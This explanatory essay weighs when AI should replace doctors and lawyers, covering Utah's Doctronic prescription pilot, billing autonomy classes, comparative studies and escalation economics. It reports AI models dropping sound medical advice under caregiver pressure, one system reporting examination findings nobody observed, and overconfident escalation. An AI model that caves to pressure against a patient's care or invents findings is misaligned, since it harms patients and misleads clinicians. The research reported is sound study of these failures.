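# When AI should not replace doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals

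## What does it mean to replace a licensed professional?

A licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is someone the state authorises to do work reserved for licence holders, and can discipline or bar for doing it badly. AI systems can now make many of the judgments that these licences reserve, and the US state of Utah has been testing some systems in that role since January 2026. The dispute over such tests concerns safety, trust and access to help, but it is also partly about words, because people use "replace" for quite different arrangements.

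Renewing a blood pressure prescription shows the range. A patient has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for two years. Her prescription has run out, and someone has to decide whether she gets another 90 days of tablets. There is more to this than a signature. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which carries signatures from October 2025 in spite of its title, sets out eight checks for the AI system of Doctronic, a health technology company. The system must establish the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, whether it still works, any new side effects, interactions with other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests, allergies, and current symptoms. A doctor and an AI system could divide that work in four ways:

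- The doctor decides with AI help. Software collects the history and points out, say, a possible interaction, and the doctor makes up her own mind.
- The doctor approves an AI recommendation. The software concludes that the patient should have the renewal, but nothing reaches the pharmacy until a doctor agrees.
- The AI acts and a doctor checks later. The pharmacy fills the order at once, and the patient may have been taking the tablets for days when a doctor opens the file.
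- The AI acts alone. No doctor ever looks at this patient's case, though one may look at a sample of other people's.

Doctronic's pilot moves down this list. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, so the software alone approves most of them. In every phase, the system must escalate difficult cases to a doctor instead of deciding them itself.

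An AI replaces a licensed professional in a decision when that decision takes effect before any person has reviewed the case, even if someone checks it later. A doctor who uses AI for help, or who must approve each of its recommendations, still makes the decision. Other frameworks draw the line in much the same place. IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) describes autonomous systems as ones that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the critical step at Level 3, where software moves from advising to carrying out delegated work.

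For a lisinopril renewal, a check an hour afterward usually protects the patient almost as well as a check an hour before. But some decisions do all their damage within an hour, so it matters whether the check comes before or after the decision takes effect.

When a professional only has to approve an AI's decisions, the AI can end up replacing the professional. A doctor who approves a long queue of prescription renewals without reading them has decided nothing, even if the record shows the doctor's approval. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis by generative AI, distinguishes formal from meaningful oversight for this reason. A clinician's name on a prescription does not prove that the clinician decided anything either. Nolla Health, whose app has prescribed acne creams in Utah since October 2026, puts a clinician's name on each prescription although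 no person writes it, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Doctronic's contract likewise provides for a "named prescriber" who relies on the software and never deals with the patient.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the Doctronic pilot in terms of both replacement and support. It presented the system as the first AI to "legally prescribe routine refills", but also quoted a state senator's assurance that automation there "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment". In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that every refill calls for reassessment and clinical judgment. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response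 to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the company would have to show consistent safety before this changed. That is a good answer for the approval phase, when the AI has replaced nobody. The board's objection is stronger for the later phases, for which the state was relying on results it did not yet have.

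### What a licence does, and what it costs

A licence controls entry to the work, usually through a degree and examinations. It also imposes duties throughout the holder's career, such as keeping adequate records and continuing to train. The holder must meet a standard of care, the level of skill the law expects of a reasonably competent professional, and can be penalised for falling short. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* lists failure to meet the standard of care as an example of unprofessional conduct, for which a board can reprimand a doctor or restrict, suspend or revoke the licence. Within 24 hours, the federation alerts other states where the doctor is licensed, which makes it harder to escape a disciplinary record by moving to another state.

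Malpractice claims are separate from board discipline, which is meant to protect future patients. A board acts after a complaint, an investigation and a hearing, and its finding means that the doctor broke the state's medical practice law. A malpractice claim seeks compensation for a particular patient, and an insurer may settle it without anyone determining fault.

The usual justification for licensing is that professional advice is a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. A patient whose blood pressure stays high cannot tell whether the doctor chose the wrong treatment or the disease is hard to treat, so she relies on the doctor's licence instead of her own judgment.

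Utah's Doctronic pilot separates these functions. It runs in a regulatory sandbox, a limited trial in which a state suspends specified rules for one product and monitors the results. The licensing division has agreed not to act against Doctronic's software for unauthorised practice, meaning reserved work done without a licence, and not to discipline the named prescriber merely for being named. The contract does not change a harmed patient's legal remedies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Utah's three newer agreements also leave the standard of care unchanged. The state can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, which is a crude substitute for revoking a licence.

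A state could go further and license the software itself. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal for "digital boards" that would hear complaints about AI systems and could put them on probation or suspend their licences. So software's current lack of a licence is, on its own, a weak reason to keep it out of licensed work. It matters more which of the licence's protections a patient or client would lose, and whether anything else provides them.

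Economists' more basic complaint is that licensing limits supply and raises prices. Kleiner and Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, studied occupations, such as opticians, that some states license and others do not. According to Clement's summary of their estimates in *The (negative) value of a job license* (2020), licensing such an occupation raised average wages by 15 per cent and cut employment by 29 per cent. Customers were willing to pay more for the extra quality, but this offset only 80 per cent of the rise in price. The overall loss was 12 per cent of the surplus that the occupation generates for workers and consumers. A review for IZA World of Labor found little evidence that licensing improves quality, health or safety in developed countries.

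Those figures do not transfer to medicine and law. Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so Kleiner and Soltas had no unlicensed state to compare, and they say their analysis reveals little about such professions. It is still plausible that licensing in these professions keeps down the number of practitioners as well as keeping out the incompetent. According to Doctronic's proposal to Utah, all but five of the state's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. For a patient in one of those areas, the alternative to an AI renewal may be a gap in treatment. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the company defended the pilot with the example of a patient who has taken the same blood pressure drug for two years with no change, and argued that automating such renewals would free doctors for complex care.

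The economists' complaint is also a reason to read the professions' own statements with some care, because existing practitioners benefit from barriers to entry. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would write that suspicion into law. But the complaint does not show that any particular judgment is safe to hand over to AI.

### How billing codes sort medical AI

American medicine already classifies AI by how much of the work it does, for billing. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US clinicians use to bill, known as Current Procedural Terminology (CPT). An appendix sorts AI services into three classes based on the software's output. In 2021 one code carried such a label, and the editorial panel has now accepted 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

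The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* gives the current definitions, which the panel revised in May 2026. Assistive software presents relevant data without deriving a score or drawing a conclusion, and a clinician must interpret the data. Augmentative software derives a new measure that a clinician can use, such as a scan-based estimate of how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a clinician's involvement at the time. In the lisinopril case, highlighting unusual readings would be assistive, calculating a validated risk score would be augmentative, and concluding that the prescription should be renewed would be autonomous.

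That last class has three levels. At Level I the software recommends, and a clinician must accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II the action goes ahead unless a clinician, given a reasonable opportunity, stops it. At Level III the software starts the action itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes, with clinicians reviewing its performance over time. The match with the four ways of dividing the work is therefore loose:

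| Division of the work | Nearest billing class | Has the AI replaced the doctor? |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides with AI help | Assistive or augmentative | No |
| Doctor approves an AI recommendation | Autonomous, Level I | No, provided the doctor reads the case |
| AI acts unless a doctor stops it first | Autonomous, Level II | Yes, whenever nobody looks in time |
| AI acts and a doctor checks later | Autonomous, Level III | Yes |
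| AI acts alone | Level III at most, since that level still requires oversight | Yes |

A billing code can thus label software "autonomous" even though the software has replaced nobody. The code for AI reading of retinal images, for example, is at Level I. According to an alert in the National Law Review, the law may require human oversight of a service even when its billing code is autonomous. Regulators have no settled terms of their own. Slides from the State of Utah on AI in medical practice list the line between autonomous and assistive AI among the gaps in regulation.

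### Three proposed limits

If replacement is sometimes acceptable, we need a way to identify the cases where it is not. Three conditions might do this, but each needs to be tested and could turn out to be too broad or wrong.

One reason not to replace a licensed professional with AI is that its mistakes could cause irreversible harm when no human can step in. Harm is irreversible if no later decision, treatment, appeal or payment can repair it. For example, an AI system might tell a patient with chest pain, at night and with no doctor on call, that she can safely stay at home. Or it might misjudge the last day for filing a claim, so that the client loses the right to sue. Both conditions matter, because a doctor or lawyer who can intervene in time can correct an error that might otherwise be permanent. The argument is weaker if the human who might step in makes more such errors than the AI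 does.

Some decisions rest on trust in a person. A patient with advanced cancer who is deciding whether to stop treatment may want advice from someone who knows her and will have to face her family. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty may need to tell his lawyer things he has told nobody else. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) calls trust the foundation of medical practice. This is the profession's own view of itself, and evidence that people confide in software just as readily would count against it.

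The remaining possibility is that no rule covers the case, so there is nothing to encode. This happens when a doctor's patient has two diseases whose guidelines give opposite advice, or when a judge must decide whether an old statute applies to a technology its drafters never imagined. Utah's pilot already applies a version of this limit by requiring Doctronic's system to escalate any case outside established guidelines. But "nothing to encode" suits older software, which followed rules that programmers wrote. A language model will produce an answer whether or not a rule exists, so the claim has to be that its answers in such cases are poor, or that a machine should not give them.

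### "Cannot" and "should not"

People often confuse two objections to replacing licensed professionals with AI. The first is that AI cannot do the work well. This is a claim about performance, so tests can refute it and a better model may make it obsolete. The second is that AI should not do the work even if it does it well. Anyone who makes this objection has to name something of value that would be missing even when the AI's answer is right.

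John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, has argued both from what a doctor's job involves and from what AI can do. He told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as arriving at an answer. Later that year, according to HealthDay, he said that AI systems practising on their own should meet the high standards that apply to humans, and that he did not think they could. The AMA's framework combines the two arguments in its statement that patients rely on physicians for "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. Software may acquire synthesis and discernment, which are abilities, but no gain in skill would make it accountable, because accountability is an arrangement under which someone answers for the result.

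The three conditions divide in a similar way. Irreversible harm matters mainly because AI systems make mistakes, so it should matter less as their error rate falls. Dependence on trust would remain an objection even if a system never made mistakes. The absence of a rule can support either objection, because the system may guess badly, or it may guess well but lack the authority to decide.

If software renewed lisinopril with fewer mistakes than doctors make, the Utah board's concern about missed side effects and interactions would be a reason to prefer the software. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) raises a concern that greater accuracy would not resolve: doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on their other health problems. Utah partly addresses this by requiring patients to see a physician at regular intervals,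 in person or remotely. It has done less to settle who is responsible for the renewals that still go wrong. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, and the state has agreed not to discipline the doctor named on the prescription merely for allowing their name to be used.

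## Does AI already do the work better than doctors and lawyers?

If software makes far fewer mistakes than doctors, keeping a doctor in charge for the sake of accountability will harm some patients. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, published in the journal JAMA in August 2026, makes the strongest case that medicine has reached this point or soon will. Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler of the University of Pennsylvania wrote it with Neal Khosla, chief executive of the online clinic Curai Health, and his father, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* quotes their conclusion that, in cognitive tasks, AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI.

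The authors argue that language models already match or outperform doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. Their claim excludes surgery, childbirth and other physical work. They expect the gap to widen, because the models keep improving while doctors who rely on them risk losing their own skills. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports their forecast that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" cognitive workflows by 2030. Once AI alone is reliably better, they argue, a doctor who can overrule it will tend to make care worse. The rest of their argument depends on the comparison with doctors, because overruling AI makes care worse only if its decisions were better to begin with.

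Both Khoslas could profit if regulators and insurers accepted autonomous care. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI, Curai Health and other AI ventures, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, he disclosed his stake in a start-up that his son co-founded, where doctors supervise AI assistants. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that Emanuel told Vinod Khosla for years that doctors' work was too complex to automate, and changed his mind only about a year before the viewpoint appeared. The Khoslas' interests are a reason to examine the studies closely, and so are Google's, because its researchers produced several of them.

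The AMA's John Whyte rejected both the viewpoint's conclusion and its evidence. He told Axios that medicine is more than diagnosis, calling it "an art". According to TecnoAndroid, he also objected that many of the studies are simulations without blinding and that some do not support the thesis. The AMA has its own position to defend, since its delegates have adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not decide autonomously. But according to Medical Economics, the viewpoint itself acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated exams, that liability and payment rules limit live tests, and that doctors matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, for instance on cases with atypical features. Emanuel responds that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast is about the next four years.

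### From written cases to real patients

How much these studies prove depends on what the AI worked from. In a written case, someone has already picked out the relevant facts. A real patient's record is messier, and a live patient has to be questioned. The results below come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, and are all for doctors working without AI help.

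| Material | Doctors and AI system | Measure | Doctors | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six written cases | Trial with 50 doctors; GPT-4 | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 92% |
| Five written cases | Trial with 92 doctors; GPT-4 | Management reasoning score | 36% | 44% |
| Text chats with actors, 159 scenarios | 20 primary care doctors; Google's AMIE | Correct diagnosis among first three | 76% | 90% |
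| Text chats with actors, 100 scenarios over several visits | 21 primary care doctors; a later AMIE | Appropriate plan at first visit | 72% | 95% |
| Notes on 76 real emergency patients | Attending doctors; OpenAI's o1 | Exact or near diagnosis at triage | 55% | 67% |
| Records of 311 real emergency patients | Board-certified doctors; MIRA | Correct diagnosis | 78% | 88% |

AI leads in every row of the table, but some comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. In one of the viewpoint's most striking examples, a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, and at lower cost, across a set of 56. Those doctors could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Doctors would normally use such help on a difficult case, so the result shows how well they reason unaided and is weaker evidence about the care a hospital would provide.

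In the chats with actors, AMIE had to draw out the history itself, which answers the common objection that AI can only solve a case after a human has organised it. Specialists' ratings of how well it elicited the patient's complaint were favourable 97 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the doctors. But the doctors had to type to patients they could not see, a format they were not used to.

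Doctors did better than AI when they could see and hear the patient. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) compared three primary care doctors with a Google system called AI co-clinician and two other AI systems. They staged 120 video consultations based on 20 scenarios, with trainee doctors playing the patients. The doctors and co-clinician did equally well at triage, deciding how urgently a patient needed care. But the doctors scored 87 per cent for detecting warning signs, against 67 per cent for co-clinician, and 73 per cent for physical examination, against 51 per cent. The test was small, with only three doctors, and the trainees who played the patients also did the scoring and knew when they were talking to a human. Still, the results suggest that part of AI's lead in earlier studies came from having doctors communicate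 with patients by typing.

The emergency study in the table was one of six experiments that Peter Brodeur and colleagues reported in Science in 2026. An earlier version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes how they chose patients at random at a Boston hospital and collected second opinions at three points: triage, the first evaluation by a doctor, and admission. At triage, the two doctors scored 55 and 50 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* The AI's lead over the better doctor was nine patients out of 76. Narang (2026), in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, cautions that the test used only text, whereas doctors in practice also use what they see and hear.

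Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. Their system, MIRA, had to investigate each case before diagnosing it. It questioned a second AI, which played the patient and answered only from the documented history, then ordered examinations, blood tests and scans and read the findings. Four board-certified doctors worked through the same 311 cases under the same conditions. MIRA's lead over them varied by disease. It diagnosed pancreatitis correctly in 95 per cent of cases, compared with the doctors' 79 per cent, but did no better than they did on pancreatic cancer. Its overall lead was larger, at 17 percentage points, against a second group made up mostly of trainees. However, every patient in the study had one of eight conditions, whereas an emergency doctor also has to recognise patients who have none of them.

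Evidence from live care is thinner. AI's clearest win is on a narrow task, in a 2023 randomised trial that the viewpoint cites. Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. Insulin dosing suits software unusually well because it has a target number and each new blood sugar reading shows whether the last change worked. Clinicians can also restrict what the software does. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes UpDoc, an insulin-dosing system that US regulators cleared in 2025, for which clinicians set the targets and limits.

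A broader test, by Zeltzer and colleagues, covered 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A doctor then saw the patient, with the AI's recommendation available, and made her own. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes Emanuel and Baker-Butler's reply to Wachter's criticism of their viewpoint, in which they rely heavily on this study. By their account, the doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. The study answers the complaint about simulation well, since the patients and their illnesses were real. But the doctors still made the decisions, so the study could not show what would have happened if the AI's recommendations had taken effect without review.

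The same limit applies to the most carefully documented live study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). At a Boston primary care clinic, 100 patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it, but never needed to. The researchers checked the patients' charts eight weeks later and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the right one in 90 per cent of 98 cases and its first choice was right in 56 per cent.

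Specialists who did not know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans. The blinding seems to have worked, since the specialists guessed the source correctly only 59 per cent of the time. Whyte's complaint about unblinded studies therefore does not apply. The doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective, but the doctors could examine the patient and had access to AMIE's transcript, so AMIE did well to come that close.

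Most of these results come from older models, including GPT-4, o1 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models would probably reason better from the same facts, which favours the viewpoint's forecast. But better reasoning helps less when the model doesn't receive the relevant facts.

### Does the evidence carry over to law?

These comparisons are all medical, and skill at diagnosing pancreatitis is weak evidence of skill at legal research, drafting or contract review. Legal work needs its own versions of the same tests. A research question with a known answer could replace the written case, and a real contract that later led to a dispute could replace the patient's record. A live test would follow clients who relied on what the AI drafted for them.

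Reviewing a contract seems easier for AI than examining a patient in one respect, because software can read everything in the contract that a lawyer would. But the contract may not describe the client's situation. A clause that caps damages for late delivery may suit a buyer with three other suppliers and ruin a buyer with none, so a lawyer would ask whether the client has other suppliers.

Scoring is also harder because many cases have no confirmed answer. In the Boston clinic study, diagnostic tests confirmed the final diagnosis for 46 of the 98 patients. Few contracts reach a court that could settle what a clause means, so the AI's answer usually has to be compared with a lawyer's opinion. This comparison measures concordance, the share of cases in which a professional agrees with the AI, and counts the AI as wrong whenever it finds something the lawyer missed.

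### When patients and families use AI themselves

A patient who consults AI without a doctor has to supply the facts herself. Bean and colleagues at Oxford studied this in a preregistered randomised trial published in 2026. Models given the full written case named the condition far more often than lay people using those models. Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, cited the trial against the JAMA viewpoint. His explanation was that patients usually do not know which details matter, so someone has to ask.

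In their reply, Emanuel and Baker-Butler dismiss the trial as a bad study because its participants were relaying someone else's symptoms. A participant who reads that a patient has the worst headache of her life may tell the AI about a "bad headache", which a real patient would not do.

They have a point about the headache. But someone in real pain may still fail to mention her stiff neck because she does not know it matters, which was Wachter's concern. The AMIE studies cannot settle this either, because they used actors, and doctors wrote the relevant facts into the scripts. The studies with real patients address the concern better. In both, the AI interviewed the patient. In the Boston clinic, it chose its questions based on the diagnoses it was considering, then summarised what it had understood so that the patient could correct it. Lay people may well do much better with a system that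 asks them questions than with one that depends on them to type the relevant facts.

General chatbots often have to answer whatever the user asks. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors graded 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 primary care questions. They judged 5 per cent of answers from Anthropic's Claude unsafe, and 13 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. Those models are now old, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison.

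Users can also talk a newer model out of good advice. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) used clinical guidelines to write 450 cases in which someone seeks advice for an elderly parent, a child or an animal. An AI played the caregiver for up to five exchanges. In some conversations it asked neutral follow-up questions, and in others it kept pressing for a clinically worse option, while the patient's condition stayed the same.

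Most of the models gave appropriate first answers to neutral questions in 88 to 96 per cent of cases. The researchers then counted how often appropriate advice became inappropriate within five exchanges. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this happened in 4 per cent of cases under neutral questioning and 34 per cent under pressure. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 19 to 70 per cent. In one conversation, Sonnet offered unnecessary acid-reducing medicine for a baby who was spitting up milk, while still giving reasons against it. The models gave way about as much when an elderly patient asked for the worse option as when her adult child did.

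The true effect may be smaller, because an AI judge scored the conversations. On a matched subset, the judge found that pressure raised the failure rate by 47 percentage points, while two medical trainees put the increase at 20 and 17. Real caregivers may also give up sooner than the simulated ones, which never dropped their demands. No doctors took part, so the experiment does not show that they would hold out better against an insistent parent. Still, the results show that testing only first answers can overstate the quality of the advice a family ends up with. Telling the models to put the patient's care first helped only partly. In the paediatric cases, it reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate under pressure from 40 to 32 per cent.

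### Why the better average need not decide

An accuracy score counts a needless blood test and a missed heart attack as one error each. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients with chest pain, a doctor misjudges 100 and an AI system misjudges 50. If two of the doctor's mistakes and ten of the AI's involve sending home someone who is having a heart attack, the doctor is the safer choice despite making twice as many mistakes.

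A comparison of severe errors in real practice might favour either doctors or AI. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite research that puts doctors' wrong diagnoses at about 12 million a year, and they are right that human error belongs in the comparison. But an AI with good general scores can still make many dangerous mistakes. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that researchers tested 31 models on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and found a potential for severe harm in up to 22 per cent of cases. The models' safety scores correlated only moderately with their scores on existing AI and medical knowledge tests.

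Rare errors are also hard to find in small studies. The Boston clinic had no safety stops in 100 conversations, which is encouraging, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 per cent. To be reasonably sure that the rate was below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations in a row without a stop.

An AI system may also fail to notice that information is missing. In the video study, co-clinician sometimes reported examination findings that nobody had observed, apparently inferring them from how such cases usually go. It once told a patient to "follow my finger" when it had no finger, and in a case of depression it did not properly ask about self-harm. Its manner stayed polished, whereas the human doctors became less fluent when they were less sure of the condition, which patients can take as a warning. That difference should worry the US Food and Drug Administration,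 which in August 2026 suggested assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed. Examiners can assume many things about a human doctor that they would have to test in a machine.

A good average result also applies only to patients like those in the study. The Boston clinic accepted established patients who mainly spoke English, had one main complaint, owned a computer and didn't need emergency care. It excluded known pregnancies and mental health problems, and volunteers were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. Even after this screening, two people revealed a pregnancy-related or mental health concern while chatting with AMIE, because the reason on their chart was not what they wanted to discuss. The researchers could remove them from the study, but a service that makes decisions on its own would have to recognise such patients and hand them over to a human.

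For someone who cannot get a doctor, an AI system that is somewhat worse than a doctor could still be much better than leaving an infection untreated. In the Hindustan Times article, an Indian hospital doctor argues that India must avoid AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor, partly because systems that work elsewhere may not suit Indian patients. That is a good reason to test the systems in India before using them there. But the test should compare patients who use the AI with people in the same position who do not, rather than with doctors' patients, and should record whether they get better. Accurate diagnosis may not be enough to improve their health. The same article mentions a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

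## Why does irreversible harm call for more caution?

Suppose a doctor is considering an irreversible treatment. It has a 60 per cent chance of helping the patient, a gain of 10, and a 40 per cent chance of harming her, a loss of 12. Treating her now is worth 1.2 on average (0.6 × 10 minus 0.4 × 12), which is better than doing nothing. But a perfect test would show beforehand whether the treatment will help or harm her. If the test and the delay together cause a loss of 1 whatever the result, waiting is worth 5 on average (0.6 × 10 minus 1), because the doctor then treats her only if the treatment will help.

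Now suppose that doctors could repair most of the harm, so that a bad outcome meant a loss of only 2 for her. With the same odds and the same test, treating her at once would be worth 5.2 and waiting would still be worth 5, so treating her at once would be better. The test prevents an average loss of 4.8 when the harm is permanent but only 0.8 when most of it is repairable, and waiting for the test reduces the value by 1 in both cases. Irreversible harm calls for more caution because it makes finding out first more valuable. With these odds, waiting is better whenever the loss that nobody can repair is greater than 2.5.

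### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists call this advantage of waiting option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their model, which Fisher restates in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), an owner can develop a piece of wild land now or later. Development is permanent, and by the later date she will know more about what the land is worth developed and undeveloped. Analysts often replaced these uncertain future values with their averages, which amounts to assuming that the owner must settle the land's future today. This can only understate the case for waiting, because choosing with more information is never worse on average than choosing without it, provided that waiting itself does no harm.

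Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In an example from Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), a factory costs $800 and will make one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10 per cent interest, building now is worth $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, is worth $386. A firm that builds today gives up the chance to see the price first, and Dixit and Pindyck count that lost chance as part of the cost of building.

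Fisher argued that the environmental and business versions of option value are the same. A reply, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, separates the value of new information from the value of postponement. In the treatment example, the information is worth 4.8, but the advantage of waiting is 3.8 after subtracting the burden of the test and the delay. The doctor should use the 3.8 when deciding whether to wait.

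All of that advantage comes from the harm avoided. If a successful treatment gained 20 instead of 10, waiting would still be better by the same 3.8, because the patient gets that gain with or without the wait. If the doctor learns nothing by waiting, there is no advantage, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* stresses. A test no better than a coin toss would leave the patient worse off by 1 and give the doctor no new information.

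Real tests fall in between. If the test gave the right answer 80 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 2.84, less than with a perfect test but still more than treating at once. A human reviewer is an imperfect test of this kind.

### When to pass a case on

Escalating a case takes extra resources, but it gives an AI system a second judgement before anything permanent happens. In 1970, Chow worked out when this is worthwhile for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The program should decline to answer when its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the harm of an error, exceeds the harm of passing the case on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where an error is five times as harmful as passing the case on. The program should answer "yes" if it puts the probability of "yes" above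 80 per cent, "no" if it puts it below 20 per cent, and otherwise decline.

An error is worse when the harm is permanent, so the system has to be surer before it acts. If an error is 100 times as bad as passing the case on for review, the system should act only when it is at least 99 per cent sure. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows the harm of passing a case on to vary from patient to patient. That harm is greater at night, for example, if the nearest doctor is an hour away.

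This version of the rule assumes that whoever receives the case gets it right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption for an AI system deciding whether to hand a task to a stronger one. Leaving aside the running cost of the first system, escalation pays when:

(AI's chance of error − reviewer's chance of error) × cost of an error > cost of review and delay

Suppose the AI would be wrong in 2 per cent of cases like this one, and that review and delay add a loss of 5. The table shows the average total loss from leaving the decision to the AI or passing it to one of two doctors.

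| Cost of an error | AI decides | Doctor wrong in 1% of cases | Doctor wrong in 3% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 105 | 305 |

When an error costs only 100, neither doctor is worth consulting. As errors become more serious, consulting the more accurate doctor becomes more worthwhile, while consulting the less accurate one does more damage, adding 6 to the average cost in the top row and 105 in the bottom row. Irreversibility makes the doctor's errors more costly as well as the AI's, so it is no reason to prefer a human who makes more of them. Anyone who wants a human to make irreversible decisions because the AI might be wrong also needs a premise about how each of them errs.

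### What the case for a human still needs

One such premise is that the AI does badly on unfamiliar cases. Suppose 900 of a clinic's 1,000 cases are familiar, and the AI gets 1 per cent of them wrong while a doctor gets 3 per cent wrong. In the 100 unfamiliar cases, the AI gets 20 per cent wrong and the doctor 10 per cent. The AI alone makes 29 errors and the doctor alone makes 37, but if the AI passes all the unfamiliar cases to the doctor, the total falls to 19. So a doctor who is worse on average can still be the right person to decide a particular case.

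That improvement depends on the AI recognising unfamiliar cases. If it recognises only 20 of the 100, the total is 27 errors, barely better than the AI alone. Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, finding that the limiting problem is cases where the system is "confidently wrong" and that a better estimate of its own reliability helps more than a better rule for escalating.

In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight language models judge their own reliability. The models predicted recorded human decisions or preferences, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a traveller kept a hotel booking, and then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate it. The researchers inferred the models' confidence from how often they escalated, and found overconfidence in 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and type of case. On average, OpenAI's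 GPT-5-mini seemed to expect 80 per cent accuracy and achieved 78, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some comments that it had to judge as toxic or not.

The researchers then trained one small model to compare the expected harm from an error with the drawbacks of escalating. When they gave it the likely accuracy of its prediction, it made almost every decision correctly, even on a new type of task. When they withheld that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84 per cent. The training had taught the model to make the comparison but not to estimate its own reliability, and a patient with an unusual illness depends on that estimate. The models were well behind today's best, and none of the tasks was medical or legal, so the percentages are weak evidence about current clinical systems. The experiment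 is more useful as a template for testing a medical or legal system before anyone relies on it to escalate.

Another premise is that one model repeats its mistakes for everyone who uses it. Suppose 500 patients share a rare combination of conditions. Doctors who decide independently, and are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, will harm about 50 of them. A single model has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the combination, but if it does, it harms all 500. On average, the model harms 25 patients. On these figures alone, the doctors are preferable only if harming 500 people is more than 20 times as bad as harming 50.

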